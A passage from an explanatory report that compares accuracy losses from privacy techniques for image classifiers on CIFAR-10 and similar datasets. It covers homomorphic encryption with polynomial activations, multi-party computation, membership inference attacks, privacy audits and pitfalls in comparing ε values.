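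Researchers have also used very different public data for CIFAR-10, which makes their results hard to compare. Some used all of ImageNet, while others used 2,000 of its photographs or a single specially chosen picture. Mokhtari and colleagues propose four standard settings: no public data, ImageNet, the web collection LAION-2B, and no restrictions. They don't treat any setting as the main one, because legal or ethical rules may prevent some organisations from using large web collections.

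Real private data may not resemble any public dataset. Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds: "Transfermania", where public data represents sensitive tasks well and pre-training solves most of the problem, and "Privacyland", where it doesn't and pre-training helps little. We can't tell from CIFAR-10 which world we live in, because its images come from the web, like those in the public datasets. The type of public data matters for medical images. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reports that private chest X-ray models did much better after pre-training on other chest X-rays than on ImageNet.

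Finally, the best pre-trained models tend to be large. If a model is too large to run on a phone or a laptop, its users have to send their data to a company's server, so better protection for the training data can mean less privacy for the users. This is a bigger problem for language models than for the image classifiers discussed here. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that a network with 250 million parameters needs about 1 GB of memory, which a good consumer graphics card can handle.

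## How much accuracy is lost when a network works on encrypted images?

Running a network on encrypted images usually reduces accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, recent systems score between 0.2 and 2.3 percentage points below comparable networks on unencrypted images, and a small MNIST network loses no accuracy. Training from scratch with differential privacy reduces accuracy far more, but it protects the training set, while encryption protects the image a user sends. The main drawback of encryption is that it is slow. A single CIFAR-10 image can take from ten seconds to most of an hour, depending on the system and the computer.

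### Why encrypted networks need polynomials

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers that it can't read. Much of a network uses only these two operations, since convolutions and fully connected layers multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. Batch normalisation, which DP-SGD rules out, also works here, because after training it only multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds another. Developers can also merge it into the layer before it.

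The server can't apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, because it would have to check the sign of each value, which encryption hides. It can't build ReLU from additions and multiplications either, because these produce only polynomials, and no polynomial is flat on one side of zero and a sloping line on the other. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, has the same problem, because $\max(a,b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$. Designers usually replace it with average pooling, which needs only additions and one fixed multiplication.

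For ReLU, they substitute a polynomial activation that resembles it over a limited range. Between −2 and 2, the quadratic with the smallest possible maximum error is

$$p(x) = \tfrac14 x^2 + \tfrac12 x + \tfrac18 .$$

| $x$ | ReLU | $p(x)$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.125 | 2.125 |
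| 10 | 10 | 30.125 | 20.125 |
| −10 | 0 | 20.125 | 20.125 |

The error never exceeds 0.125 within the fitted range, but beyond it the error grows with the square of $x$, and later layers make it worse. If the layers between activations left values unchanged, an input of 10 would become about 30 after one activation, 242 after two and 14,770 after three, whereas ReLU would keep it at 10.

Chielle, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *PAPER*, prevent this problem, known as "escaping activations", during training. They add a penalty to the loss whenever the input to an activation falls outside the range from −2 to 2. They also clip such inputs, but only during training, because clipping requires comparisons, which can't be done in the encrypted network. An 18-layer network reached more than 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a suitable penalty, but only 11% to 15%, hardly better than guessing, when the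 penalty was too weak.

Researchers disagree about how simple the polynomial can be. *Activate Me!* (2025) reports a failed attempt to train ResNet-20, a 20-layer version of a standard image network, with $x^2$ as its activation, and attributes the failure to the limited flexibility of low-degree polynomials in deep networks. But Chielle and colleagues trained networks of up to 32 layers with quadratics fitted to ReLU, which suggests that unstable training was the larger obstacle.

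### Why better polynomials take longer

A higher-degree polynomial can approximate ReLU more closely, but doubling the degree only about halves the smallest possible error because ReLU has a corner at zero. Smooth functions are easier to approximate. In *PRISM*, Elkhatib, Sekmen and Hasan (2025) fitted degree-4 polynomials between −7 and 7. The largest error was 0.331 for ReLU but 0.067 for softplus, a rounded version of ReLU given by $\ln(1+e^x)$.

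Higher degrees take more time because the server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row. Most recent systems use the CKKS encryption scheme, which works with approximate real numbers. It multiplies each number by a large scaling factor and rounds the result to an integer before encrypting it. Multiplying two encrypted numbers also multiplies their scaling factors, so the server then has to divide one out. Each division normally uses up one "level" of the ciphertext, the encrypted block that holds the numbers. Once a ciphertext has no levels left, the server can't multiply it again.

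The number of levels that a calculation needs is its multiplicative depth, the length of its longest chain of multiplications in which each uses the result of the one before. Computing $x^4$ takes two multiplications in a row, because the server can square $x$ and then square the result. For an activation of degree $d$, Chielle and colleagues give the depth as

$$\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + 1,$$

where the extra 1 is for multiplying by the coefficients. Degree 2 therefore needs two levels, degree 4 needs three and degree 59 needs seven. An 18-layer ResNet has 17 activations, so degree-4 polynomials take up 51 levels. The other layers bring the total to 87.

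Developers can provide more levels by choosing larger encryption parameters, but this slows down every operation. The alternative is bootstrapping, in which the server converts the ciphertext to a form with more levels, without decrypting it, so that the computation can continue. The conversion adds an unwanted multiple of a known number to the data, which the server removes using another polynomial approximation. Bootstrapping is slow and slightly inaccurate. *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took up 73% and 82% of the running time in two earlier versions of ResNet-20.

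AutoFHE, a system that chooses polynomials and bootstrapping points automatically, can trade speed for accuracy. Chielle and colleagues ran its two published ResNet-20 configurations on their own server. The one with 5 bootstrapping layers reached 91.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and took 1,173 seconds per image. The one with 11 reached 92.89% but took 2,147 seconds, about 16 minutes longer.

Chielle and colleagues' own networks, which avoid bootstrapping, ran faster on the same server. The team uses quadratic activations and rescales each one so that its leading coefficient is 1, adjusting the weights of neighbouring layers to compensate. This rescaling saves a multiplication without changing what the network computes. Combined with merging layers and dividing out scaling factors less often, it reduces the 18-layer network from 87 levels to 18.

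### From CryptoNets to an encrypted ResNet

In 2016, *CryptoNets* reached 99% accuracy on encrypted images from MNIST, an easy dataset. It made about 59,000 predictions per hour on a single PC. Its network was shallow and used $x^2$ as its activation, so it needed few levels and no bootstrapping.

The approach did not extend well to photographs. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Deep Neural Network* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2021) gives 77% as the best earlier CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks with simple polynomial activations under comparable encryption schemes. Lee, Kang and colleagues instead ran a standard ResNet-20, trained as usual with ReLU, on encrypted images.

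To keep the trained weights, they needed a very precise substitute for ReLU. They wrote it as

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12\, x\,(1 + \text{sign}(x))$$

and approximated the sign function by applying three polynomials one after another, of degrees 15, 15 and 27. The combination has a degree of 6,075 but is much cheaper to compute than a single general polynomial of that degree. Its average error is about 2⁻¹⁶, or 0.000015. In trial runs, no input to the approximated functions was larger than 37.1, so Lee and colleagues fitted the polynomials for inputs up to 40. A single larger value could ruin the whole prediction.

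Bootstrapping created a similar risk. One image required 1,149 bootstrapping operations, each with a small chance of producing a useless value. Lee and colleagues' formula for the combined risk implies that about one image in four would have failed with the failure rate usual at the time. They lowered the risk to about two in a million by fitting the polynomial within bootstrapping over a wider range of values, which took more computation.

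The encrypted network classified 90.67% of its test images correctly, compared with 91.89% for the original ResNet-20, but the two networks were tested on different sets of images. The original network's accuracy covers all 10,000 test images. Lee and colleagues tested the encrypted network on only 75, because each image took about four hours on a server with two large processors. On those 75, the original network classified 67 correctly and the encrypted one 68, and they disagreed on only one image. The experiment showed that a standard network could run on encrypted images with almost unchanged results, but 75 images are too few to measure a loss of one or two points.

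### Current accuracy and speed

*NPUFHE* (Changke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small MNIST network, with three fully connected layers and two squaring activations, on 1,000 encrypted digits. Its accuracy was 98.20% with and without encryption. Both versions used squaring activations, so the experiment isolates the effect of encrypted arithmetic, which was zero. It doesn't show whether a ReLU network would have been more accurate.

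An encrypted ResNet-20 classified 92.21% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.41% for the unencrypted reference, a net increase of 20 mistakes in 10,000 images. The encrypted network uses a degree-59 polynomial and bootstraps 19 times per image. Processing one image took 810.7 seconds on a single processor core and 9.87 seconds on an NPU, a chip designed for running neural networks.

The deeper network also lost more numerical precision. After decryption, the MNIST outputs differed from the reference by at most about a hundred-millionth, while the ResNet-20 outputs differed by up to 0.012. An error of 0.012 can change the predicted class only if the two highest outputs are almost tied.

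Chielle and colleagues' results let us separate the accuracy lost by redesigning a network from the accuracy lost by running it encrypted. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies for single networks. The encrypted system also rounds the weights to a small set of shared values to save time.

| Network | With ReLU | With quadratics, unencrypted | Encrypted system | Loss from quadratics (points) | Further loss (points) |
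|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 92.57% | 90.41% | 90.26% | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.57% | 93.73% | 93.62% | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-20 | 94.84% | 94.06% | 94.01% | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-32 | 95.23% | 93.86% | 93.75% | 1.37 | 0.11 |

Replacing ReLU causes 88% to 94% of the loss, depending on the network. The rest is smaller than the 0.2 to 0.5 points by which accuracy varies between training runs. Testing the encrypted ResNet-20 on all 10,000 images one at a time would take 36 days at 314 seconds per image, so some of these accuracies may have been measured by running the same calculations without encryption. Even so, the small remaining loss is consistent with the experiments by Changke and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, where encrypted arithmetic changed few or no predictions.

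Chielle and colleagues summarise their CIFAR-10 results more favourably, as between 1.1 points below ReLU and 0.3 points above. Those figures depend on averaging the outputs of two separately trained networks, which fit in one ciphertext because it can hold more values than one network needs. Averaging also improves ordinary networks. Their best encrypted pair of ResNet-20s reached 95.08%, compared with 94.84% for one ReLU network and 95.57% for a pair. When both sides use two networks, encryption loses between 0.5 and 1.6 points on CIFAR-10.

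The following table compares the recent ResNet-20 results on CIFAR-10. Each baseline is the unencrypted network, or pair of networks, that the developers tested themselves.

| System | Encrypted accuracy | Baseline | Gap (points) | Error ratio | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changke and colleagues | 92.21% | 92.41% | 0.20 | 1.03 | 811 s (one core), 9.87 s (NPU) |
| Chielle and colleagues, one network | 94.01% | 94.84% | 0.83 | 1.16 | 314 s (two 64-core processors) |
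| Chielle and colleagues, two networks | 95.08% | 95.57% | 0.49 | 1.11 | 611 s (two 64-core processors) |

Changke and colleagues report the smallest gap but also the lowest accuracy, because their ResNet-20 was weaker to begin with. A user who cares about correct answers would prefer the other system. The running times are hard to compare because the hardware is so different. Memory is also a constraint, as Chielle and colleagues' encrypted ResNet-20 needs roughly 170 to 280 GB.

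Another way to save time is to run less of the network on encrypted data. In Pacifo, the user's computer runs the early layers of ResNet-20 and encrypts only their output, and the server runs the rest. Li and colleagues report that this takes 16.9 seconds per image. The early layers come from a public pre-trained network and stay fixed, so the server's owner can share them with users without revealing its own training. The system keeps 95% to 99% of the original accuracy, depending on the task. For a network with 92% accuracy, that would mean a loss of 0.9 to 4.6 points.

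### Harder tasks

The gap from replacing ReLU with quadratics was wider on harder datasets. Chielle and colleagues trained the same 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. These are accuracies of single, unencrypted networks, averaged over ten training runs:

| Dataset | With ReLU | With quadratics | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
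|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.23% | 93.86% | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.58% | 73.93% | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 61.37% | 56.78% | 4.59 | 1.12 |

The accuracy loss in percentage points is more than three times as large on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. But the number of mistakes grows by a larger proportion on CIFAR-10 than on the harder tasks.

Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPoly-HE*, also conclude that convolutional networks lose more accuracy with polynomial activations as tasks get harder. Their method learns a separate polynomial for each network and dataset. With it, a ResNet-18 reached 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.5% on CIFAR-100. ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 94.8% and 86.1% on the same datasets.

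Their experiments can't establish the conclusion, because they don't include versions of these networks with the usual activations. CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 for any network. In Chielle and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 with ReLU was 18 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The 28-point difference for the ResNet-18 with learned polynomials therefore includes a large drop that encryption didn't cause.

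The accuracies are also weak evidence of how accurate a fully encrypted network would be. The transformers processed each image unencrypted up to the final classification step. The convolutional layers of the ResNets seem to have run unencrypted too, since the list of running times has no entry for them and the encryption settings allow only two or three multiplications in a row. The learned activation also clips its input to a fixed range before applying the polynomial. Clipping requires a comparison, so a fully encrypted version would have to omit or approximate it, which could lower accuracy.

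*PRISM*, by three of the same researchers, needs the same caution. It reports 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and 78.16% on CIFAR-100 for encrypted inference with degree-4 polynomials. On CIFAR-10, Elkhatib and colleagues computed all the convolutions on unencrypted images and encrypted only the features that enter the last layers. The user's computer then decrypted the intermediate values, applied the activation, and encrypted the results. For CIFAR-100, the encryption settings leave room for only one multiplication. A ResNet-18 with degree-4 activations needs dozens, so the network can't have run encrypted from start to finish. The 78.16% mostly measures an ordinary network with polynomial activations and should not count as evidence that deep encrypted networks keep their accuracy on CIFAR-100.

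### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation avoids some of these limits by dividing the work among several computers, none of which can read the data. In secret sharing, a user splits a number $x$ into a random number $r$ and the difference $x - r$ and gives each part to a different server. Neither part reveals $x$ by itself. The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them. The protection fails if the servers pool their parts.

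Two parties can make comparisons using a garbled circuit, in which one encodes a small logical calculation and the other carries it out without learning the values involved. This makes an exact ReLU possible. Li and colleagues describe Gazelle, a system that uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and garbled circuits for the activations. The user's computer has to exchange data with the server throughout, whereas with purely homomorphic encryption it can send one message and wait for the answer.

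A network with exact ReLUs need not lose any accuracy. Losses arise when designers cut communication by replacing ReLUs with polynomials or by storing numbers with few digits. PILLAR, a design for this setting, does both, using degree-4 polynomials whose coefficients have only 10 binary digits after the point. Chielle and colleagues retrained it on eight combinations of network and dataset and found it 6.5 points less accurate than ReLU on average. The average loss on the four CIFAR-10 networks was 2.5 points, which implies an average of more than 10 points on the harder datasets. Chielle and colleagues developed a competing method, and their test measured only the redesigned network, without any multi-party computation.

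Low precision can distort a polynomial even inside its fitted range. The softplus polynomial in *PRISM* has a coefficient of −0.00068 for $x^4$. The nearest number with 10 binary digits is −0.00098. At $x = 7$, $x^4$ is 2,401, so rounding the coefficients shifts the result by about 0.7, ten times the polynomial's original maximum error. PILLAR therefore chooses coefficients that fit the available digits from the start, and Chielle and colleagues do the same. For their quadratics, this improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.2 points over simple rounding, because a quadratic has no very small coefficients.

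### The answer can still reveal training data

None of these methods protects the training data, because anyone who receives the network's answers can still use them for a membership inference attack. Chielle and colleagues say their system is not designed to prevent such leaks. Lee and colleagues have the server convert the scores to probabilities before returning them, to make the model harder to copy, but the membership attack uses those probabilities.

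Protecting both the user and the training set would mean training the network with DP-SGD and then running it on encrypted images. The combined accuracy loss might differ from the sum of the two separate losses, because the two methods work best with different network designs. Networks trained with DP-SGD usually use group normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation calculated from the current image. Under encryption, the division and square root need polynomial approximations, while batch normalisation needs none. Averaging two separately trained networks, which helped Chielle and colleagues, would also mean training on the private data twice, so each network could use only part of the privacy budget.

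## Can accuracy figures be compared when the privacy behind them differs?

Two accuracy figures are directly comparable only if the networks have the same kind of privacy guarantee, with the same ε calculated in the same way. Published results on CIFAR-10 often differ in at least one of these respects. Trained networks can also be compared by how much they leak under attack, even if their defences offer no guarantee. However, an attack gives only a lower bound on the leakage, because a better attack may find more.

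### What ε allows an attacker to learn

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain image was in the training set. The attacker starts with some odds, examines the network and revises them. Leaving δ aside, differential privacy limits the revision:

$$\text{odds afterwards} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{odds before}$$

An attacker's odds can grow by a factor of at most about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,980 at ε = 8. An attacker who starts with a probability of 0.1% can reach at most 0.27% at ε = 1, but 75% at ε = 8. For an attacker who starts at 50%, the limits are 73% and 99.97%.

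The same limit applies to an attack's detection rate, the share of training images it correctly identifies as members:

$$\text{detection rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

If an attack has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly calls 0.1% of non-member images members, it can detect at most 0.27% of members at ε = 1 and 5.5% at ε = 4. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an attack to detect practically all of them. Experiments are needed to show whether a network with such a loose privacy budget leaks that much.

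### Attacks on private networks

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2018), in *Membership Inference Attack against Differentially Private Deep Learning Model*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They trained networks with the same designs and DP-SGD method as the 2016 experiments, then attacked them with shadow models. They trained each network on only 15,000 CIFAR-10 images or 17,500 MNIST digits, so its accuracy is lower than in 2016. The table gives the attack's average accuracy across the ten classes, where guessing would score 50%.

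| ε | Highest attack accuracy allowed | Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack on MNIST | CIFAR-10 network's accuracy | MNIST network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 50.8% | 50.7% | 25.3% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 52.4% | 53.3% | 45.0% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 56.3% | 58.7% | 60.7% | 90.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 58.3% | 60.0% | 68.1% | 93.2% |

The attack's success stayed far below the limit at every privacy budget. Rahman and colleagues still conclude that private networks become vulnerable once they are accurate enough to be useful, a point they place at ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 4 for MNIST.

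These MNIST results need caution because the reported attack accuracy and F1 score can't both be right. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of "member" guesses that are right, is 0.83 at ε = 8. When half of the tested images are members, an attack with 60% accuracy can't have an F1 score above about 0.73.

More recent attacks have not done clearly better on average. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) tested four of them against DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 1, which gave an ε of about 6 to 9. All four performed close to random guessing.

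### What audits find

An audit uses attacks to put a lower limit on a training method's true ε. The auditor adds an unusual example, called a canary, to the training data of some networks and leaves it out of others. If an attack can tell the two groups apart, ε must be at least

$$\ln\frac{\text{detection rate} - \delta}{\text{false positive rate}} .$$

Early audits used many training runs. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how later audits use much less computation by testing many independent canaries in a single run.

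Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, trained 400 networks for each audit, half of them with the canary. The proven ε was 10 in every case. Their audits found the following values:

| Canary | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| Image altered to fool a network | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| Artificial image in the direction where the training data vary least | 3.46 | 2.93 |

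Modi and colleagues used statistical shortcuts that can make audit estimates of ε too high, but a weak canary can make them too low. On CIFAR-10, the choice of canary alone changed the result by a factor of six. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that a one-run audit with randomly mislabelled CIFAR-10 images found an average ε of only 0.31 when the proven value was 8. Canaries designed by an optimisation algorithm, combined with a better audit procedure, gave estimates several times higher.

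Auditors with more access get much closer to the proven ε. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), the auditor sees every intermediate state of a CIFAR-10 training run and inserts artificial gradients instead of images. This approach gave nearly tight results for the basic operation that DP-SGD repeats, which is adding noise to a random sample. Modi and colleagues cite other audits that came within about 30% of the proven ε, some using only the finished network. According to *Let's Ask Gauss*, auditors can get tight results without observing the training if they start the network from worst-case parameters.

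Audits under ordinary conditions find less leakage than the proven limit because the proof also covers attackers and training conditions that most users will never face. No fixed correction, such as treating ε = 8 as if it were 1, can account for the difference, because it depends on the attacker, the canary and how the network was trained.

### Why average attack success hides the most exposed people

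Researchers usually evaluate a defence by attacking thousands of images and reporting the overall success rate. Aerni and colleagues show the flaw in this method with a deliberately absurd defence that protects everyone in the dataset except one person, whose membership it publishes. In a dataset of 50,000 records, the attack's overall detection rate exceeds its false positive rate by at most 1/50,000, so the defence passes the test even though the exposed person has no privacy.

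Ordinary networks have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) to measure the risk for each image in CIFAR-10, attacking 20,000 networks that were each trained without protection on a random half of the dataset. Any good network is confident about an easy image, whether or not it trained on that image. LiRA therefore uses shadow models to estimate how confident a network would be about each image with and without training on it, then checks which estimate better matches the target network's confidence.

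At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected about 4% of members overall. For the most exposed image, it detected membership 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a ship on land. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) also finds that outliers are more vulnerable, even in networks that don't overfit. In a medical dataset, the outliers could be patients with rare conditions.

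Training 20,000 networks for every defence would be impractical, so Aerni and colleagues developed a test that needs only 64 networks and 500 canaries. Each canary goes into the training data of half the networks, and the other 49,500 images go into all of them. The canaries have to be about as easy to detect as the most exposed image. Attacking the 500 most exposed natural images gave a detection rate of only 63%, because the risk falls quickly after the first few. Randomly mislabelled images came close to the 99.9% rate for the most exposed image.

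### Five defences without a guarantee

With this test, Aerni and colleagues re-examined five empirical defences on CIFAR-10. They tuned the adjustable ones for the best privacy while keeping accuracy at 88% or higher. For comparison, they trained networks with DP-SGD and modern techniques, such as training on several altered copies of each image, but added so little noise that the formal guarantee is worthless. The detection rates below are for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The first column of rates comes from standard LiRA on random images, and the second from attacks and canaries adapted to each defence.

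| Method | Intended protection | Accuracy | Random images detected | Canaries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains for low confidence and scrambles the reported confidence | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling too low | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | A student network learns from teachers that never saw the image in question | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
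| Self-supervised learning, SimCLR | Learns image features without labels | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning, MoCo | Learns image features without labels | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation (DFKD) | A student network learns only from synthetic images | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,558 | Clipping and noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | Clipping and noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
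| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 billion | Clipping and noise | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | – | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

The stronger test changes the ranking of the defences as well as the numbers. Data-free distillation looks safest of the five on random images but is second worst on canaries. Its student model trains without any real images but still learns wrong labels that the teacher memorised.

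Other defences needed different attacks. HAMP keeps the order of the predicted classes but scrambles the confidence values that LiRA relies on. Aerni and colleagues therefore showed the network 18 shifted or flipped versions of an image and recorded only which ones it classified correctly. Even this attack probably understates the leak, since LiRA was more than twice as successful when they switched off the scrambling.

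SELENA's teachers provably reveal nothing about an image when someone queries them only on that image. But CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates, and a teacher that learned a mislabelled image will often give its near-duplicate the same wrong label, which the student then learns from the near-duplicate. The detection rate is only about 50% because the near-duplicate was in the training data half of the time. When it was always there, the rate rose to 99.7%.

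For self-supervised learning, which makes little use of labels, the canaries were unusual images from ImageNet. The attack used the feature extractor directly, so it had more access than the attacks on the other defences.

With one exception, none of the five defences protected privacy better than a well-tuned DP-SGD network of similar accuracy. HAMP, the best of them on canaries, leaked about ten times as much as the DP-SGD network with 88.3% accuracy. SELENA and data-free distillation were slightly more accurate than the 91.1% network, but their detection rates were at least 5.5 times as high. The exception was SELENA, which beat DP-SGD when Aerni and colleagues raised DP-SGD's accuracy to 91.8%, though they consider both networks unsuitable for critical uses.

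DP-SGD's last 0.7 points of accuracy came from halving the noise multiplier and training for 25 epochs instead of 16, which also raised its detection rate from 9.5% to 63.2%. Both values of ε are far too large to guarantee meaningful privacy, so they could not have been used to predict this jump.

These results don't show that an ε of 180 million is safe. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detection rate of 9.5% implies an ε of at least 4.6 by the audit formula, but the formula can't give a bound above 6.9 even for a completely exposed record. The experiments also cover only one dataset, and Aerni and colleagues don't claim that their attacks are the best possible. They do show that earlier comparisons had underestimated DP-SGD as a practical defence.

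### Later defences and attacks

Modi and colleagues reproduced the 28.5% detection rate against HAMP in their own code, then tried the same attack on a new defence they had developed. This defence repeatedly removes the training images with the largest gradients in each class, since the network is most likely to memorise these. Over 100 epochs, it removed 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10. Although the defence added no noise, the attack detected only 0.95% of the mislabelled canaries.

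That comparison favours the new method. The attack was built for HAMP, which hides the model's confidence. The filter doesn't, so an attack like LiRA would test it harder. Mislabelled canaries are also the kind of image the filter targets.

More usefully, the filter can be combined with DP-SGD without increasing ε. Each image's score depends only on that image and the current private network. If two datasets differ in one record, they still differ in at most one after the highest-scoring images are removed from each, so the usual proof applies. In the audits at ε = 10, filtering reduced all the CIFAR-10 estimates to 0.07 or less. On MNIST, it reduced two estimates to zero and the estimate for mislabelled images to 0.69. Accuracy fell by less than 1.3 points in every case.

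Modi and colleagues say that a low audit result is not a formal guarantee against all attacks. Either the filtered networks leak less, or current audits miss the leak. Removing unusual images could also make a network less accurate for minority groups, though they found the effect mild when the groups were large enough or the filter removed few images.

Attacks are also starting to need less computation. LiRA needs dozens of shadow models, which can take too much computation to train when the target is large. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) replaces them with similar images, either from a test set or from an image generator. The target network's confidence on these neighbours indicates how confident it would be about the original image if it had not trained on it. The paper tests the method with the same set-up of 500 canaries and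 64 networks, including RelaxLoss and DP-SGD. The method clearly beat the previous attack that needs no extra training and came much closer to LiRA's performance. The computation needed to train shadow models is therefore not a good reason to assume that a network is safe.

### Why equal values of ε can mean different things

Two DP-SGD networks with the same published ε may differ in protection, partly because ε depends on the privacy accountant used to calculate it. In the MNIST example from 2016, the same training run has an ε of 1.26 under one accountant and 9.34 under another. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that a tighter accountant can make a result look better even though the training hasn't changed. They recommend that researchers name their accountant and report accuracy at fixed ε values of 1, 3, 5 and 8. Without fixed values, readers have to judge, for example, whether 90% accuracy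 at ε = 1 is better than 95% at ε = 2.

Some papers train on shuffled batches but calculate ε as if the batches were randomly sampled, which can matter even more. Modi and colleagues list De and colleagues' record-setting paper among them. In the same MNIST example, the ε of 1.26 assumes independent sampling. For shuffled batches, a simpler analysis that ignores the random order of the images guarantees only ε ≈ 13. The true value may be well below 13, but it has not been proven to be as low as 1.26.

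Searching for good training settings adds privacy loss that published budgets usually leave out. Under the basic composition rule, the budgets of separate runs on the same data add up, so 20 trial runs at ε = 3 have a total ε of 60. This is a crude upper limit, and better analyses give lower ones, especially if only the best network is published. Still, a result from one run and the best result from many don't have the same guarantee, even if both papers report ε = 3.

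Researchers also define neighbouring datasets differently. Some count two datasets as neighbours if one record has been added or removed, others if one record has been replaced with another. Replacing a record means removing one and adding one, so a guarantee of ε = 4 under the first definition becomes a weaker guarantee of ε = 8 under the second. The permitted change in odds grows from a factor of 55 to a factor of 2,981. Modi and colleagues use the first definition because it gives the tightest analysis of DP-SGD.

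The privacy proof behind an accuracy figure can be wrong. Mokhtari and colleagues say mistakes in such proofs are notoriously easy to make, and their public leaderboard marks every new result as unverified until someone reproduces it and confirms that they believe the proof.

### A higher accuracy under a weaker guarantee

Rao and colleagues' end-to-end framework, published in July 2026, shows that comparing accuracy at equal ε can be misleading. The framework reached 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, which they compare with 56.4% for De and colleagues' DP-SGD network. Part of this 27-point lead comes from the choice of baseline, because Tang and colleagues had already reached 72.3% with DP-SGD at the same ε. The lead over that result is 11 points.

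The rest comes with weaker protection, because the framework is meant to protect the training images but not their labels. Rao and colleagues justify this by arguing that a chest X-ray can identify a patient, while the diagnosis may already be in a public registry.

For each training image $x$, the method works as follows:

1. The network computes its class probabilities $p(x)$.
2. The algorithm draws random probabilities $\tilde p$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to 1:
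$$\tilde p \sim \mathrm{Dir}\big(r\,p(x) + \alpha\big)$$
3. It computes the loss $-\log \tilde p_y$ from the random probability of the correct label $y$.
4. It computes the gradient of this loss and updates the network, without clipping the gradient or adding noise to it.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, $\alpha$ is 3 and $r$ is 0.235. If the network is certain that an image shows a cat, the random probability for "cat" averages 10.7%, and the probability for each other class averages 9.9%. One random draw therefore reveals almost nothing about the network's prediction.

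The gradient reveals much more. Rao and colleagues prove that, at the network's output, the gradient's average over the random draws has the same direction as the ordinary gradient but is shorter. A higher learning rate can make up for the shorter length, which helps explain the high accuracy. On MNIST, the method reaches 99.37% at ε = 1, close to the 99.51% reached without privacy.

The gradient's dependence on the image itself seems to break the privacy proof. If a batch contains a single image and the network's first layer is fully connected, the change in the weights leading to any one unit is a multiple of the image's pixel values. The random draw affects only the multiple, so an attacker who knows the weights before and after the step can see the picture. This is harder with real batches, which mix about 250 images, but a guarantee at ε = 1 has to hold for a single image too.

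Rao and colleagues do not report running membership inference attacks on their networks. A canary test could test their stated ε, because their definition of privacy covers adding or removing a record. At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack should detect more than about 0.27% of the canaries. A clearly higher rate would show that the stated ε is wrong, but a lower rate would not confirm it.

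## Why does the cost grow on harder tasks?

At the same ε, private training lowers accuracy by more percentage points on harder tasks. The error ratio often stays flat or falls, partly because a network that already makes many mistakes can't make many times as many. Some evidence supports three causes of the growing loss in accuracy. Harder tasks need more training steps, each class supplies less of the training signal when there are more classes, and harder datasets probably contain more rare examples, which private networks have trouble learning. Network size seems to matter less.

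### The same method on three datasets

Zhang ran the same private training methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Fashion-MNIST has the same format and number of images as MNIST, but its ten classes are harder to tell apart. The table shows how the results of training a network from scratch with plain DP-SGD change when ε tightens from 8 to 1. The last column assumes that a network can't do worse than random guessing, which gets 90% of the images wrong.

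| Dataset | Accuracy at ε = 8 | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Drop (points) | Errors multiply by | Largest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
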